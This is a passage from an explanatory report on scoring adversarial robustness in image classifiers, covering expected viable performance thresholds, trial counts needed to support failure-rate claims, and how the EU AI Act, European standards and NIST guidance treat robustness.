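Bunzel refuses to combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, because any such score hides information. The cost formula does combine them, but the user can see and change the weights. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score with an adjustable threshold instead, the accuracy below which a system is no longer worth using. Its example is a program that sorts post by reading handwriting. If more than 5% of the program's answers are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the labour it saves, so 80% accuracy is no better than 60%.

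Write a(δ) for accuracy at a budget of δ, τ for the minimum useful accuracy, and D for the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. Then

expected viable performance = area under a(δ) from δ = 0 to δ = D

This is the area under the whole accuracy curve, which Scionis and colleagues also use for ranking, cut off where the model stops being useful. For the running example, the invented errors given earlier for budgets from 0 to 64 steps, joined by straight lines, produce these scores:

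| Minimum useful accuracy | Budget at which the model falls below it | Expected viable performance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 70% | 8 steps | 6.9 steps |
| 25% | 21.2 steps | 12.6 steps |

For users without a threshold of their own, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default that depends on the number of classes C:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 × √( (1/C) × (1 − 1/C) )

This gives a threshold of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and only 1.7% for a thousand. A model that meets it does clearly better than guessing, but that is far from being useful. McCoppin and colleagues say that the threshold should be based on the costs and benefits of the application.

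The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. With a threshold of 70%, McCoppin and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 scored higher than versions trained against larger ones. Training against larger changes lowered accuracy where it was above 70% and raised it mainly where it was too low to count. With a threshold of 95%, MeanSparse, one of the models in the cost calculation, scores zero because its clean accuracy is 93.6%. The standard model therefore ranks above it, despite failing under tiny changes. That would be an odd definition of robustness, though the ranking is right for the post office if 5% error really is its limit.

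Like the index of Scionis and colleagues, the score gives equal weight to every budget up to its cutoff. "Expected" therefore refers to uncertainty about the attacker's limit, not to an average attack.

Testing at widely spaced budgets can also distort the score. McCoppin and colleagues approximate the area from a series of tested budgets and set accuracies below the threshold to zero. With only the budgets in the running example, their method gives 9.7 steps for a threshold of 70% and 5.5 for 71%, although the actual areas are 6.9 and 6.7. They advise testing at closely spaced budgets, which takes many more attacks.

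### How many trials a threshold needs

If a system fails with probability r on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/r trials without a failure. For r = 0.1%, 3,000 such trials are enough, because 0.999^3,000 is just under 5%.

The test is hard on good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer:

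| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

Looser thresholds also require a margin. To claim with 95% confidence that robust error is below 30%, a tester can find no more than about 2,925 errors in 10,000 images, or about 276 in 1,000. The 30% error measured in the running example therefore doesn't support that claim.

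Repeated attempts at one target do not count as independent trials of the system. A developer also cannot keep retesting until the result is good. A system that fails exactly 0.1% of the time passes the 3,000-trial test about once in 20 runs, so a developer who runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one pass. If the developer repairs the model after a failure, the next test needs new trials.

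This confidence applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the developer has to show that no attack works. Three thousand failed attacks of known kinds can support a claim about those kinds, which is useful if real attackers copy published methods. A claim about every permitted change needs a proof, or at least a serious attempt by skilled people to design a new attack.

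### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). It names adversarial examples and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them. It gives no error rate, perturbation budget or number of attempts. It also allows backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, which is closer to limiting harm, as FAR.AI proposes, than to raising a model's score.

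These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed both dates. It left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

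Any numbers are more likely to come from technical standards. Under the law, a system that meets the harmonised standard for a requirement is presumed to comply with that requirement. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a draft of another, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. DIN says the draft covers adversarial examples and will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal, but its description doesn't specify who sets that goal.

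The legal scholarship is also recent. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe that earlier work had paid these provisions little attention, and they identify shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks and defences by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. They measure risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the result would be, much as the cost formula does. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application, and their guidance is voluntary. In a separate presentation, Vassilev states that it is "impossible" to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at once, so organisations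 have to set priorities for each use. This is sound advice for the models now available, but "impossible" goes further than the evidence for images, since nobody knows how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable.

A general law can reasonably leave out a number. The break-even share in the cost calculation ranges from 0.078% to 43.9% depending only on how much an error costs, and a required robust accuracy of 70% would mean nothing without a threat model. But until someone defines "appropriate", a developer can't test a system against it and a regulator can't show that the system falls short. A standard could require developers to state what changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, which error counts and how much clean accuracy the system keeps. The threshold could then be set for each use.
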